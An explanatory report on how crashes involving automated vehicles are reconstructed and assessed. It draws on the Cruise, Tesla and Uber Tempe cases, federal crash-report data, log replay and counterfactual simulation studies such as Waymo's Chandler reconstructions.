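On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise was then General Motors' robotaxi company. Its car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

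In January 2024, Cruise published two reviews it had commissioned. One, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, used the car's data to work out what the software had done. It found the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, so after the first stop it had no representation of a person under the car.

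The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities and found that more than 100 Cruise employees, some of them senior, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the video and relied on it to convey what had happened. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, which Cruise disputed.

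Cruise also left the dragging out of both written reports required by the version of the Standing General Order then in force, one due within a day and the other after ten days. A reader of those reports would have asked whether the car could have avoided hitting a woman who had been thrown in front of it, and might well have concluded that it could not. The reader would have had no reason to ask why the car drove off again, which was the more serious failure and the one that other Cruise cars could repeat.

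The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel's finding deserves some weight because the firm had interviewed the people involved and read their messages, but Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, and the prosecutors had more reason to pursue the question of intent.

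The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. California's Public Utilities Commission later fined the company $112,500, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and the agreement with prosecutors that November added a $500,000 fine. For a company of Cruise's size, losing the permits was a much heavier penalty than these fines, which total about $2.1 million. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

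### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of video and vehicle data, and then deleted its own copy. Police and later the plaintiffs' lawyers tried for years to obtain this data, but Tesla maintained that it did not have the data. In 2024 a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the memory of the car's Autopilot computer, along with signs that Tesla's servers had received the upload. Tesla then found the snapshot on its own systems. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of concealing evidence, while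 its lawyer told the court that the company had been clumsy but had hidden nothing.

Whichever account is right, the design of the system made the dispute possible. Once the car had deleted its copy of the data, the company the families were suing held the only intact one, and the families could not check its statement that it had nothing to hand over. They obtained data anyway because the deletion had left it recoverable and they could afford someone able to extract it, but few crash victims could count on either.

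On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to appeal.

The crash happened two years before the Standing General Order existed. Today a company in Tesla's position would have to report it within five days of learning of it, and update the report if data it had thought unavailable turned up. Investigators would find out earlier and more formally what data exists, but the order would not give them or anyone else access to it.

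### What pooled reports can support

Thousands of reports together might reveal patterns that a single report can't. But the reports on their own can't be used to compare companies' crash rates, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. A company with twice as many crashes as its rival may have driven four times as far. Better data collection can also make a company look worse. NHTSA points out that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of and report crashes that another manufacturer never hears about.

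*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types between automated vehicles and human drivers. Jang reduces 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes by removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the system wasn't engaged. A large language model then classifies each crash from its narrative, using the scheme from NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, which also provides the human baseline. That sample ends in 2024, so the comparison covers only the 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024. The main results use the 576 of these that had no driver on board.

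Companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers would not report to the police, so Jang repeats the comparison using several thresholds for how serious a crash must be to count. Two differences hold under every threshold. The share of driverless-car crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio is 0.19 to 0.56. For example, if one in five human drivers' crashes involved a single vehicle, between one in 26 and one in 9 driverless-car crashes would.

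A smaller share doesn't establish better driving, because a fleet routed to avoid left turns across traffic would produce the same result as one that made those turns more skilfully. The finding on turns also depends on the model's reading of the narratives, since the form has no field to confirm it. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because Jang could check it against the form's entries, and the model's errors made the difference look smaller than it is.

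Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. The comparison assumes that how often a vehicle is hit from behind mostly reflects how much it is on the road. If driverless cars are hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang checked for this and found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact slightly less often than human-driven cars. This is only partly reassuring, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when it is hit.

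#### How the forms mislead

Some apparent findings in the federal data come from differences in how companies fill in the form. When a car has no driver, Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, while Cruise entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)". A researcher who selects only "None" therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. When Tesla entered the "Remote" code for a 2 mph crash in Houston, Electrek took this to mean that a remote employee had been driving. That may be right, given the two Austin crashes, but the code alone doesn't establish it, because Cruise used the same code for ordinary driverless operation.

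Tow records can also make automated vehicles' crashes look more serious than they were, because fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. There were 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, driverless cars appear to have ten times the share of reversing crashes that human drivers have. When Jang counts only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remain.

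Empty cars also distort comparisons of injuries between automated and human-driven crashes. About half of the driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the gap in injuries.

#### Silent narratives

The narratives are the weakest part of the data, because companies write them and can leave things out. Jang measured some of the omissions by comparing the narratives with the tick-box fields on the same forms. The form listed a police agency in 512 crashes, but in 237 of these the narrative never mentioned the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to them. The same happened in 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment and 18 of 241 with an injury. The study's narrative-based count of serious crashes is therefore a minimum.

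A company's wording also affected how the model assigned roles. According to the fields recording where the vehicles made contact, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model, working from the narratives, classified only 7 of those crashes that way, although it was instructed to use the geometry of the contact and ignore fault. Jang therefore used the contact fields for the rear-end result. Classifying crashes from the narratives, whether a person or a model does it, risks reproducing the company's view of who hit whom.

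This kind of check works only for facts that have their own field on the form. Cruise's reports would have passed it because they disclosed the collision and the injury, and the form had no field for whether the car had moved off with someone underneath. A reviewer needs the vehicle's own data to find an omission like that.

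## Reconstructing what the system did and why

A reconstruction is an account of where everyone was and what the automated driving system did at each moment of an incident, based on records and physical evidence. Police investigators have long worked out where everyone was in ordinary crashes. Lange, Kelly and colleagues warned in *Data Requirements for Post-Crash Analyses of Collisions* that the usual techniques would be "insufficient to the task" once vehicles drove themselves. A skid mark shows that a car braked, but not whether its software had detected a cyclist or where it predicted she would go.

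### Building the timeline

Reviewers first have to preserve the evidence. They copy the vehicle's data and note which versions of the software and map it was using, since the developer may update the fleet within days. Somebody also has to measure the scene. Arnold and Perren describe police investigators doing this with 3D laser scanners, which produce a model of the road that they can measure later. Investigators can scan the road another day, but some of the evidence may be gone by then. Police often have to search the area for cameras, including doorbells and dashcams.

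Next, reviewers align the clocks used in the different records. They calculate the offset between two records from an event that appears in both, usually the impact. If one clock also runs faster than the other, they need a second shared event, or speed traces from both records that are long enough to match against each other.

The third step is to work out how each road user moved. Matsumura, Sugiyama and Iwata (2024), in *Study on a Method for Reconstructing Pre-Crash Situations*, calculated a car's path from the speed and yaw rate in its event data recorder (yaw rate is how fast the car is turning). Adding up the yaw rate over time gives the heading θ, and adding up the speed v in that direction gives the position:

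x(t) = x₀ + ∫ v cos θ dt  and  y(t) = y₀ + ∫ v sin θ dt

They linked the path to dashcam video and projected it onto the road surface. They applied the method to a real two-vehicle collision at an intersection and found that one vehicle's automatic emergency braking was not designed to activate in that kind of collision. Someone who knew only that the system hadn't braked might have suspected a fault.

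Errors in a path calculated this way grow quickly. If the yaw-rate sensor reads half a degree per second too high, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will appear 2.2 metres too far to one side after five seconds, more than half the width of a lane. Reviewers therefore tie the path to fixed points, such as a tyre mark or a lane line in the video.

Other road users may have no recorder. Investigators can estimate a car's speed or a pedestrian's walking pace from CCTV. They can also estimate a car's speed from the length of its skid, using v = √(2μgd), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the length of the mark. Because of the square root, a 10 per cent error in friction changes the estimated speed by only about 5 per cent. The automated vehicle's sensors often give the most detailed record of other road users' movements,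 but they are part of the system under review.

Reviewers can only then compare the software's outputs with the events. For each moment, they record what the software detected, predicted, planned and commanded. Arnold and Perren recommend comparing the position, bearing and trajectory that the system assigned to each object with evidence from the scene, witnesses and CCTV. A large discrepancy suggests a fault in perception. If the two agree, the fault probably lies in a later stage.

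### The Tempe crash, second by second

The worked example here is the March 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, because its record is public. The vehicle's software is very old and a poor guide to how robotaxis drive today.

The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), slightly revises the preliminary timings. The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds, not 1.3.

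Investigators built the timeline from data that Uber supplied, including a playback of the sensor data they had requested. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group working on this part of the case included Uber's chief of staff for the programme and an adviser from Volvo, which made the car. The account therefore relies heavily on the company under investigation. Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, provided one useful check. Their data agreed with Uber's on the car's motion but could not be used to check the classifications.

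| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
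| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

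The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. It based each prediction on the usual goal of that type of object and on the object's earlier positions, known as its track history. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

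Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's track history and treated her as a newly detected object, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to pass to her right, the direction in which she was walking. That plan was unworkable 0.3 seconds later.

#### Records that point the wrong way

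The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert sounded because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection, a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. A reviewer who had only the speed trace could easily mistake this slowing for a weak reaction to the pedestrian.

Data from Volvo's restraint module can also mislead a reviewer. The module tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after the impact because it had detected that the car might be leaving the road. NTSB investigators concluded from the timing that the car's second contact with the pedestrian had triggered the module.

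The video is also misleading about how much chance a human driver would have had, because the woman becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the camera. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who was wearing dark clothes and holding a bicycle, and could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance is generous. Still, when the radar first detected the woman, she was only about 350 feet away, with nothing blocking the view.

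### How errors in timing affect the conclusion

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that avoiding the collision would take harder braking than that. A reviewer can check this using the speeds in the table, which put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, so it would have needed about 8.4 metres per second squared.

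The preliminary and final reports differ in timing by a tenth of a second, during which the car travels about 2 metres. If the timing is wrong by that much, the distance could be anything from 20 to 24 metres, and the required deceleration anything from 7.7 to 9.2 m/s². That whole range is still above the software's limit of 7 m/s².

The same error makes another conclusion uncertain. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or 9.0 metres per second squared. This falls inside the range, so reviewers can't tell from the timeline whether the tyres could have stopped the car short of her from that moment, even if the brakes had taken no time to build up force. An error of 2 metres can therefore undermine one finding without affecting another, so reviewers have to test each finding separately.

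### Which part of the system failed

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. Perception failed at the next step because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

A correct classification might not have saved her. Uber's software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could use a person's movement to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so one correct label among several wrong ones would not have helped. If the software had kept her track history through every change of label, it might have predicted her path even while classifying her as a vehicle. On this evidence, Uber's prediction design seems at least as important as the misclassification.

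NTSB investigators attribute both failures to the lack of a crosswalk. That explains the failed prediction but not the failed classification, since they also say that the software could identify pedestrians in general. It remains unexplained why the software classified the lidar data from a woman pushing a bicycle as "vehicle", "unknown" and "bicycle".

The car braked as Uber had designed it to, and the early statement that Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control was too simple. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as one that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator, because Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms. It then braked hard only if this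 would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

The one-second delay gets the most attention, but the software also severely limited how fast braking could build up. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking and had 1.2 seconds left, so removing the delay alone would not have given it full braking in time. Uber later removed the delay, raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed and allowed the software to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

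Volvo's emergency braking was also off. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands.

#### The operator and the company

This left the operator as the main safeguard. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. According to the streaming provider's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

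The vehicle's log can't explain why Uber relied on one distracted person. For that, investigators used interviews, training material and company records. They found that:

- Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.
- Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.
- When Uber did look, it found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them.
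- It trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet it had not designed the software to expect such people.

The formal finding of probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The finding does not mention the misclassification. That omission makes sense for a prototype, which people expect to make mistakes and which therefore needs other safeguards, but it would be strange for a driverless taxi, which has no driver to correct the software's mistakes.

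### Running the software again

A timeline shows what the software did, but often not which of several faults caused the incident. To find out, engineers can rerun the software on the recorded sensor data, which is known as log replay.

If the software version that was in the vehicle reproduces its recorded outputs, the engineers can change one thing at a time. For the Tempe crash, they could force the classification to "pedestrian" throughout and see whether the predicted path then crossed the car's lane. This would show whether the misclassification was decisive or the prediction would have failed anyway. The NTSB investigators drew their conclusions from the recorded outputs and the system's design, which is sound reasoning but weaker evidence than such an experiment would be.

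The replay's outputs don't always match the original ones. Software that runs many processes in parallel may handle the same data in a slightly different order on another computer, so it can classify a borderline object as a vehicle in one run and a bicycle in the other. The replay must also start early enough to rebuild the software's memory. A replay of the Tempe log that began 2 seconds before the impact would lack the track history of a bicycle that the software had already been following for over half a second.

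Replaying the log through a newer version shows whether the current software still has the problem. It gives little evidence of why the old version failed, because the two versions usually differ in many ways.

#### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop replay, the recording doesn't change in response to the software's decisions. If the software decides to brake, the next frame still comes from a car that didn't brake. This is fine for testing perception and for finding the first moment when the new software would have acted differently. After that moment, the recording no longer shows the road from where the car would have been, so the replay can't prove that the car would have avoided the collision.

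A closed-loop simulation feeds each of the software's decisions back into the simulation. If the software brakes, the simulated car slows, and the simulator generates new sensor data from the car's new position. Engineers can then see how the encounter ends, but they have to trust the model that generates the sensor data and the one that controls the other road users. If the other road users only repeat their recorded movements, a following car may hit the braking car when a real driver would probably have slowed down. If they react, the result depends on how realistic their modelled reactions are.

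The distinction matters for Uber's test of its revised software, which the NTSB describes differently in its factual and final reports. Uber reported that the September 2018 version would have correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The factual report describes the test as a simulation of "the sensor data from the crash". In the final report, the NTSB instead writes that Uber simulated the "circumstances" of the crash, including known pedestrian positions, and that the software would have prevented the crash.

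If Uber replayed the original lidar and radar data, the test is good evidence that the new software could recognise her. If it rebuilt the scene from known positions, the simulated sensor data may have been cleaner than the real data, which matters because recognition is what failed on the night. The claim about braking is much more certain. A car travelling at 44 mph can stop within 88 metres by braking gently, at about 2.2 metres per second squared. The test's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the software would have classified her at that distance, and the only evidence for that is a test Uber ran itself.

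### When one network does the driving

Much of the Tempe crash can be explained because engineers wrote the rules that mattered. Uber could identify the rule that discarded track history and change it. Some newer driving systems replace most of this chain with one neural network, which learns to turn sensor data directly into a path from large amounts of recorded driving. If Uber's car had worked this way, most of the table above might not exist. The log might contain the sensor data, a path leading straight ahead, and millions of unlabeled intermediate numbers.

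"Why did it do that?" can mean several things. It might mean "What in the scene made the difference?", which engineers can investigate by editing the recorded data and replaying it. If the network brakes when they remove the bicycle but leave the woman, the bicycle probably kept it from braking. However, a crude edit can leave traces unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be reacting to those, so engineers would want to see the same result from several different edits.

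The question might instead be about training. Perhaps the training data included very few scenes of people pushing bicycles across a dark road. Developers can search the data for similar scenes, but finding few only suggests a cause. To test it, they have to add more, retrain the network and see whether its behaviour changes. This test is expensive, but this kind of answer leads most directly to a correction.

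The question might instead be about what happened inside the network. Engineers can train a small second network, called a probe, to read something like "person at 40 metres" from the intermediate numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information was present, but the path may not have depended on it, just as Uber's software had the pedestrian's position for more than five seconds and made poor use of it. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, but a bright patch over a pedestrian doesn't show whether she made the network more or less likely to brake. A better test is to alter the internal numbers that seem to represent her and see whether the path changes.

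#### Explanations in words

A driving model can also learn to generate an explanation in ordinary language, such as "slowing for a pedestrian on the left". A reviewer can read this without knowing anything about neural networks. But if the model learned from explanations that people wrote for driving scenes, it learned what a sensible person would say about them. It could produce a convincing sentence even if something else had determined the vehicle's path.

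If the model chooses the path before writing the sentence explaining it, the sentence had no effect on the choice. If it writes the sentence first and uses it as an input to the path, the sentence could have had an effect, although the model may have learned to ignore it. Engineers can check by changing the sentence while keeping the sensor data the same. If "the road is clear" and "a pedestrian is crossing" lead to the same path, the sentence didn't control the car. They can also test whether the car slowed because of the pedestrian by removing her from the sensor data. If the car still slows, she wasn't the only reason, and may not have been a reason at all.

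Without tests of this kind, a generated explanation is best treated like a driver's statement. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. This was plausible, because using the tablet was part of her job, but the tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it in the 19 minutes before the impact.

An independent record made it possible to check her statement. Reviewers can check a model's explanation only if the developer has kept the raw sensor data and the exact version of the network that was driving.

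## Whether the collision could have been avoided

A collision was avoidable if some physically possible action, taken at or after a stated moment, would have prevented it. To apply this definition, a reviewer has to choose that moment, decide which actions the vehicle was allowed to take, and assume how everyone else would have reacted. Changing any of these can change the answer for the same crash.

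Whether the Uber crash in Tempe was avoidable depends on which moment the review starts from. The car could have stopped well short of the woman if it had braked when its radar first detected her, but perhaps not if it had braked only when its software recognised an emergency.

### Stopping distance

A car keeps moving at full speed while its driver or software responds to a hazard, and only then slows down. The stopping distance d is the sum of these two stretches:

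d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the response time and a is the deceleration under braking.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a van backs out of a driveway and blocks the lane. The car hits the van without braking. If its software needs half a second to respond and its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second squared, it needs 7.5 metres to respond and 16.1 metres to brake, or 23.6 metres in all. One second before the impact, the car is 15 metres from the van, so it can't stop in time. Three seconds before the impact, it is 45 metres away and could stop with about 21 metres to spare. To stop in time, it must start responding at least about 1.6 seconds before the impact.

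If a car could have avoided a collision by acting at one moment, the collision was also avoidable at every earlier moment, because the car could have driven as it did until then and taken the same action. There is therefore a last moment at which the car could have avoided the collision, and reporting that moment gives more information than reporting only that the collision was avoidable.

Braking too late to avoid a collision can still make it much less severe. If the software starts to respond one second before the impact, the car hits the van at about 39 km/h instead of 54 km/h, with a little over half the kinetic energy.

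The answer also depends on whether the car may steer. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, or 1.4 seconds with the response time. So at 1.5 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer stop, but it might have steered around the van if the next lane was empty. In practice the manoeuvre would take longer than this estimate, because sideways acceleration takes time to build up. If the van's driver would have stopped halfway out on hearing a horn, the car might have avoided the crash by acting even later.

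### Simple rules for labelling crashes

Engineers who generate thousands of simulated crashes to test driving software can't examine each one by hand, so they use simple rules to pick out the avoidable ones. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) sample the two seconds before each collision. They label the collision avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the car had either at least 5 metres of space to one side or a clear distance ahead of more than v²/2a + 1.5 metres, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration, set at 6.5 metres per second squared. The rule doesn't include any response time. They chose these values themselves, call them heuristic, and warn that the rule is no substitute for working out where the car could actually have gone.

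They applied it to crashes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. When the tested car drove at 60 mph, 39.8 per cent of the crashes their system generated were avoidable. The share was 80.3 per cent at 48 mph, and 84.1 per cent at 60 mph with different driving software. Each setting produced different crashes, so these figures don't show that the same crashes went from unavoidable to avoidable. The lower speed didn't raise the share for crashes from PAFOT, a competing generator, where it stayed at about 31 per cent.

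The choice of values can decide the label by itself. Take a car that drives at a constant speed into a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer:

- At 60 mph, it is 53.6 metres away two seconds before impact. The rule requires 56.8 metres, so the crash is unavoidable.
- At 48 mph, it is 42.9 metres away and the rule requires 36.9, so the crash is avoidable.
- If the rule allowed half a second for the software to respond, the requirement at 48 mph would rise to 47.6 metres and the crash would be unavoidable again.
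- If the rule looked back three seconds instead of two, the 60 mph crash would become avoidable.

The rule can also count escapes that the car could not have used. Five metres of free space satisfies it even a tenth of a second before impact, when no car could move into that space. An empty road ahead satisfies it even if another vehicle is about to hit the car from the side. The rule may be good enough for sorting test crashes, but a finding about a real crash needs a closer look at what the car could have done.

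### Re-running the crash with one thing changed

Reviewers can look more closely by using counterfactual simulation. They start from the reconstruction and choose the moment at which to change it. They then change the vehicle's action, for example by making it brake, or replace the whole driver, and run the scene forward to see whether the collision still happens. The replacement driver can be another version of the software or a model of a human. As with log replay, reviewers should first confirm that the unchanged scene reproduces the original crash.

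The inputs are never exact, so one run is not enough. For the van, suppose the response time could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 seconds and the deceleration could be 6, 7 or 8 metres per second squared. That gives nine combinations for each starting moment:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the van | Runs in which the car stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 45 m | 9 of 9 |
| 2.0 | 30 m | 9 of 9 |
| 1.7 | 25.5 m | 6 of 9 |
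| 1.5 | 22.5 m | 3 of 9 |
| 1.0 | 15 m | 0 of 9 |

The uncertainty makes no difference at three seconds or at one second, but matters a great deal in between. "Six of nine" is a two-thirds probability only if all nine combinations are equally likely. If tests on that road surface had ruled out the weakest braking, the share at 1.7 seconds would be five of six.

*XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses re-runs of this kind to build a memory of past dangers for a driving system based on a language model. It saves the state of a simulated highway before each decision, then tries every available action: carrying on, speeding up, slowing down, or changing lane to the left or right. It tests each action in the original traffic and in three versions in which the surrounding vehicles move differently. Two simple driving policies each complete a separate run of every test, and each run lasts four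 seconds in total. With all five actions available, this makes 40 runs for one moment.

An action is classed as recoverable if at least one of the two policies avoids a collision in every version of the traffic, dangerous if both policies fail in at least half of the versions, and uncertain otherwise. After a collision, the analysis works backwards to find the latest saved moment with a recoverable action. In one stored case, moving to the right lane was recoverable, while every run of the other four actions ended in a collision. A reviewer could do much more with that result than with a verdict of "avoidable", because it identifies which action left a way to avoid the collision.

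Even so, "recoverable" is a little too strong. The policy that avoids the collision may differ between versions of the traffic, so a real vehicle might need to know how the traffic would move to choose the right one. Four versions are also a very small sample.

### The Chandler reconstructions

The best-known use of this method is a 2021 Waymo study of its own software, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes within an autonomous vehicle*. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran the software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. The software is now more than five years old, so the numbers are dated, but the study's design is still useful.

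Scanlon and colleagues obtained usable records for 91 of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler in that period. They left out crashes that involved motorcycles, heavy vehicles or cars with trailers, and crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph or in places that Waymo's map did not cover, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed these crashes without knowing who the client was or what the reconstructions were for.

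The team simulated two roles: the initiator, the road user who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and the responder, who had to react. Waymo's software took over one vehicle at a time, in 52 initiator roles and 39 responder roles.

When the team replaced the original driver with Waymo's software, it adjusted the starting position so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted to the other. Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so where the original driver had been speeding, Waymo's car would otherwise have reached the junction at a different time and might have missed the other vehicle by luck. Waymo's car also started far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle.

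| Role | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator (52) | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder (39) | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the initiator role, the software avoided the crashes by stopping at red lights, giving way and staying in its lane, and never needed to brake or steer hard. In the responder role, it avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, which the team defined as braking harder than 0.5 g or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second. In the four less severe crashes, another road user turned left across its path. It hit them at 13 to 35 mph, whereas the human drivers had been travelling at 39 to 51 mph. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit it from behind.

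One of those three cars was stopped at a red light. The car might have escaped by driving through the light, so the crash was unavoidable only if we assume, reasonably, that the software had to obey the signal.

#### How much the study supports

Waymo announced in *Replaying real life* (2021) that its system had avoided or mitigated "100% of crashes" except those in which it was struck from behind. The claims in the paper itself are more cautious. The research can't prove that Waymo's robot drivers are safer than humans, although Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) described it as intended to do so.

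The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because people caused these crashes by mistakes that Waymo designed its software not to make, such as running red lights and drifting out of their lane. An automated vehicle may cause crashes in ways that people don't, and a set of human crashes doesn't include those, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. They also simulated typical sensor performance, which would be unlikely to reproduce a failure like the changing labels in Tempe.

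The responder results are more informative, but the comparison with humans favours the software. Every original driver in the sample was in a fatal crash. Drivers who met a similar red-light runner and braked in time are missing because nobody died. The software did well to avoid 82 per cent of these crashes in simulation, but that doesn't show it would do better than an ordinary driver who was paying attention. For that reason, a later Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, added a model of a human driver.

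The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result. Each crash was avoided either in all five runs or in none. This shows that randomness in the software had little effect, but all five runs normally used the same reconstruction, so they could not show whether an error in the reconstruction mattered. But where it was unclear when a traffic light had changed to amber, the team tried the possible times in half-second steps.

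Some of the intersection crashes were avoided only narrowly, so a slightly different speed or position could have reversed the outcome. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, including vehicles that might have blocked the software's view. The 82 per cent figure would be easier to trust if it came with a range.

### How other road users would have reacted

When a safety operator takes over from the software during a test drive, Waymo's engineers use simulation to check whether the software would have crashed. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), they first simulate only the Waymo vehicle, starting from its position and speed before the takeover. If the vehicle's simulated path overlaps with another road user's recorded path, they treat this as a potential collision and simulate the other person's behaviour too, since that person might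 have braked or moved aside.

The Chandler team assumed instead that the other road user did nothing to avoid the crash, even where the reconstruction showed that they had tried to. This usually makes a crash harder to avoid, so it is a cautious assumption for a company testing its own product. It isn't always cautious, because two drivers who both react may swerve the same way, and a driver following behind may fail to stop when the automated car brakes hard.

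Simulated road users can also be more dangerous than real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors for Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) compares real crashes with computer-generated ones. Drivers in the real crashes braked harder as the collision approached, while simulated drivers in two existing generators, LD-scene and Strive, mostly kept accelerating towards the automated vehicle. A reviewer who used such a generator to simulate the other driver could wrongly conclude that a crash was unavoidable.

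### Simulators that rarely produce a crash

Some newer simulators have the opposite fault. A driving world model is a neural network that generates video of how a scene will develop if the car follows a given path. It learns from recorded driving, nearly all of which ends safely, so a dangerous moment in the training data is usually followed by a narrow escape.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests how this affects the simulated outcome, using 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a real collision. The researchers gave each model one image and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. They started the simulation at four points between 2 and 0.5 seconds before impact, then watched the generated videos to see whether the collision happened.

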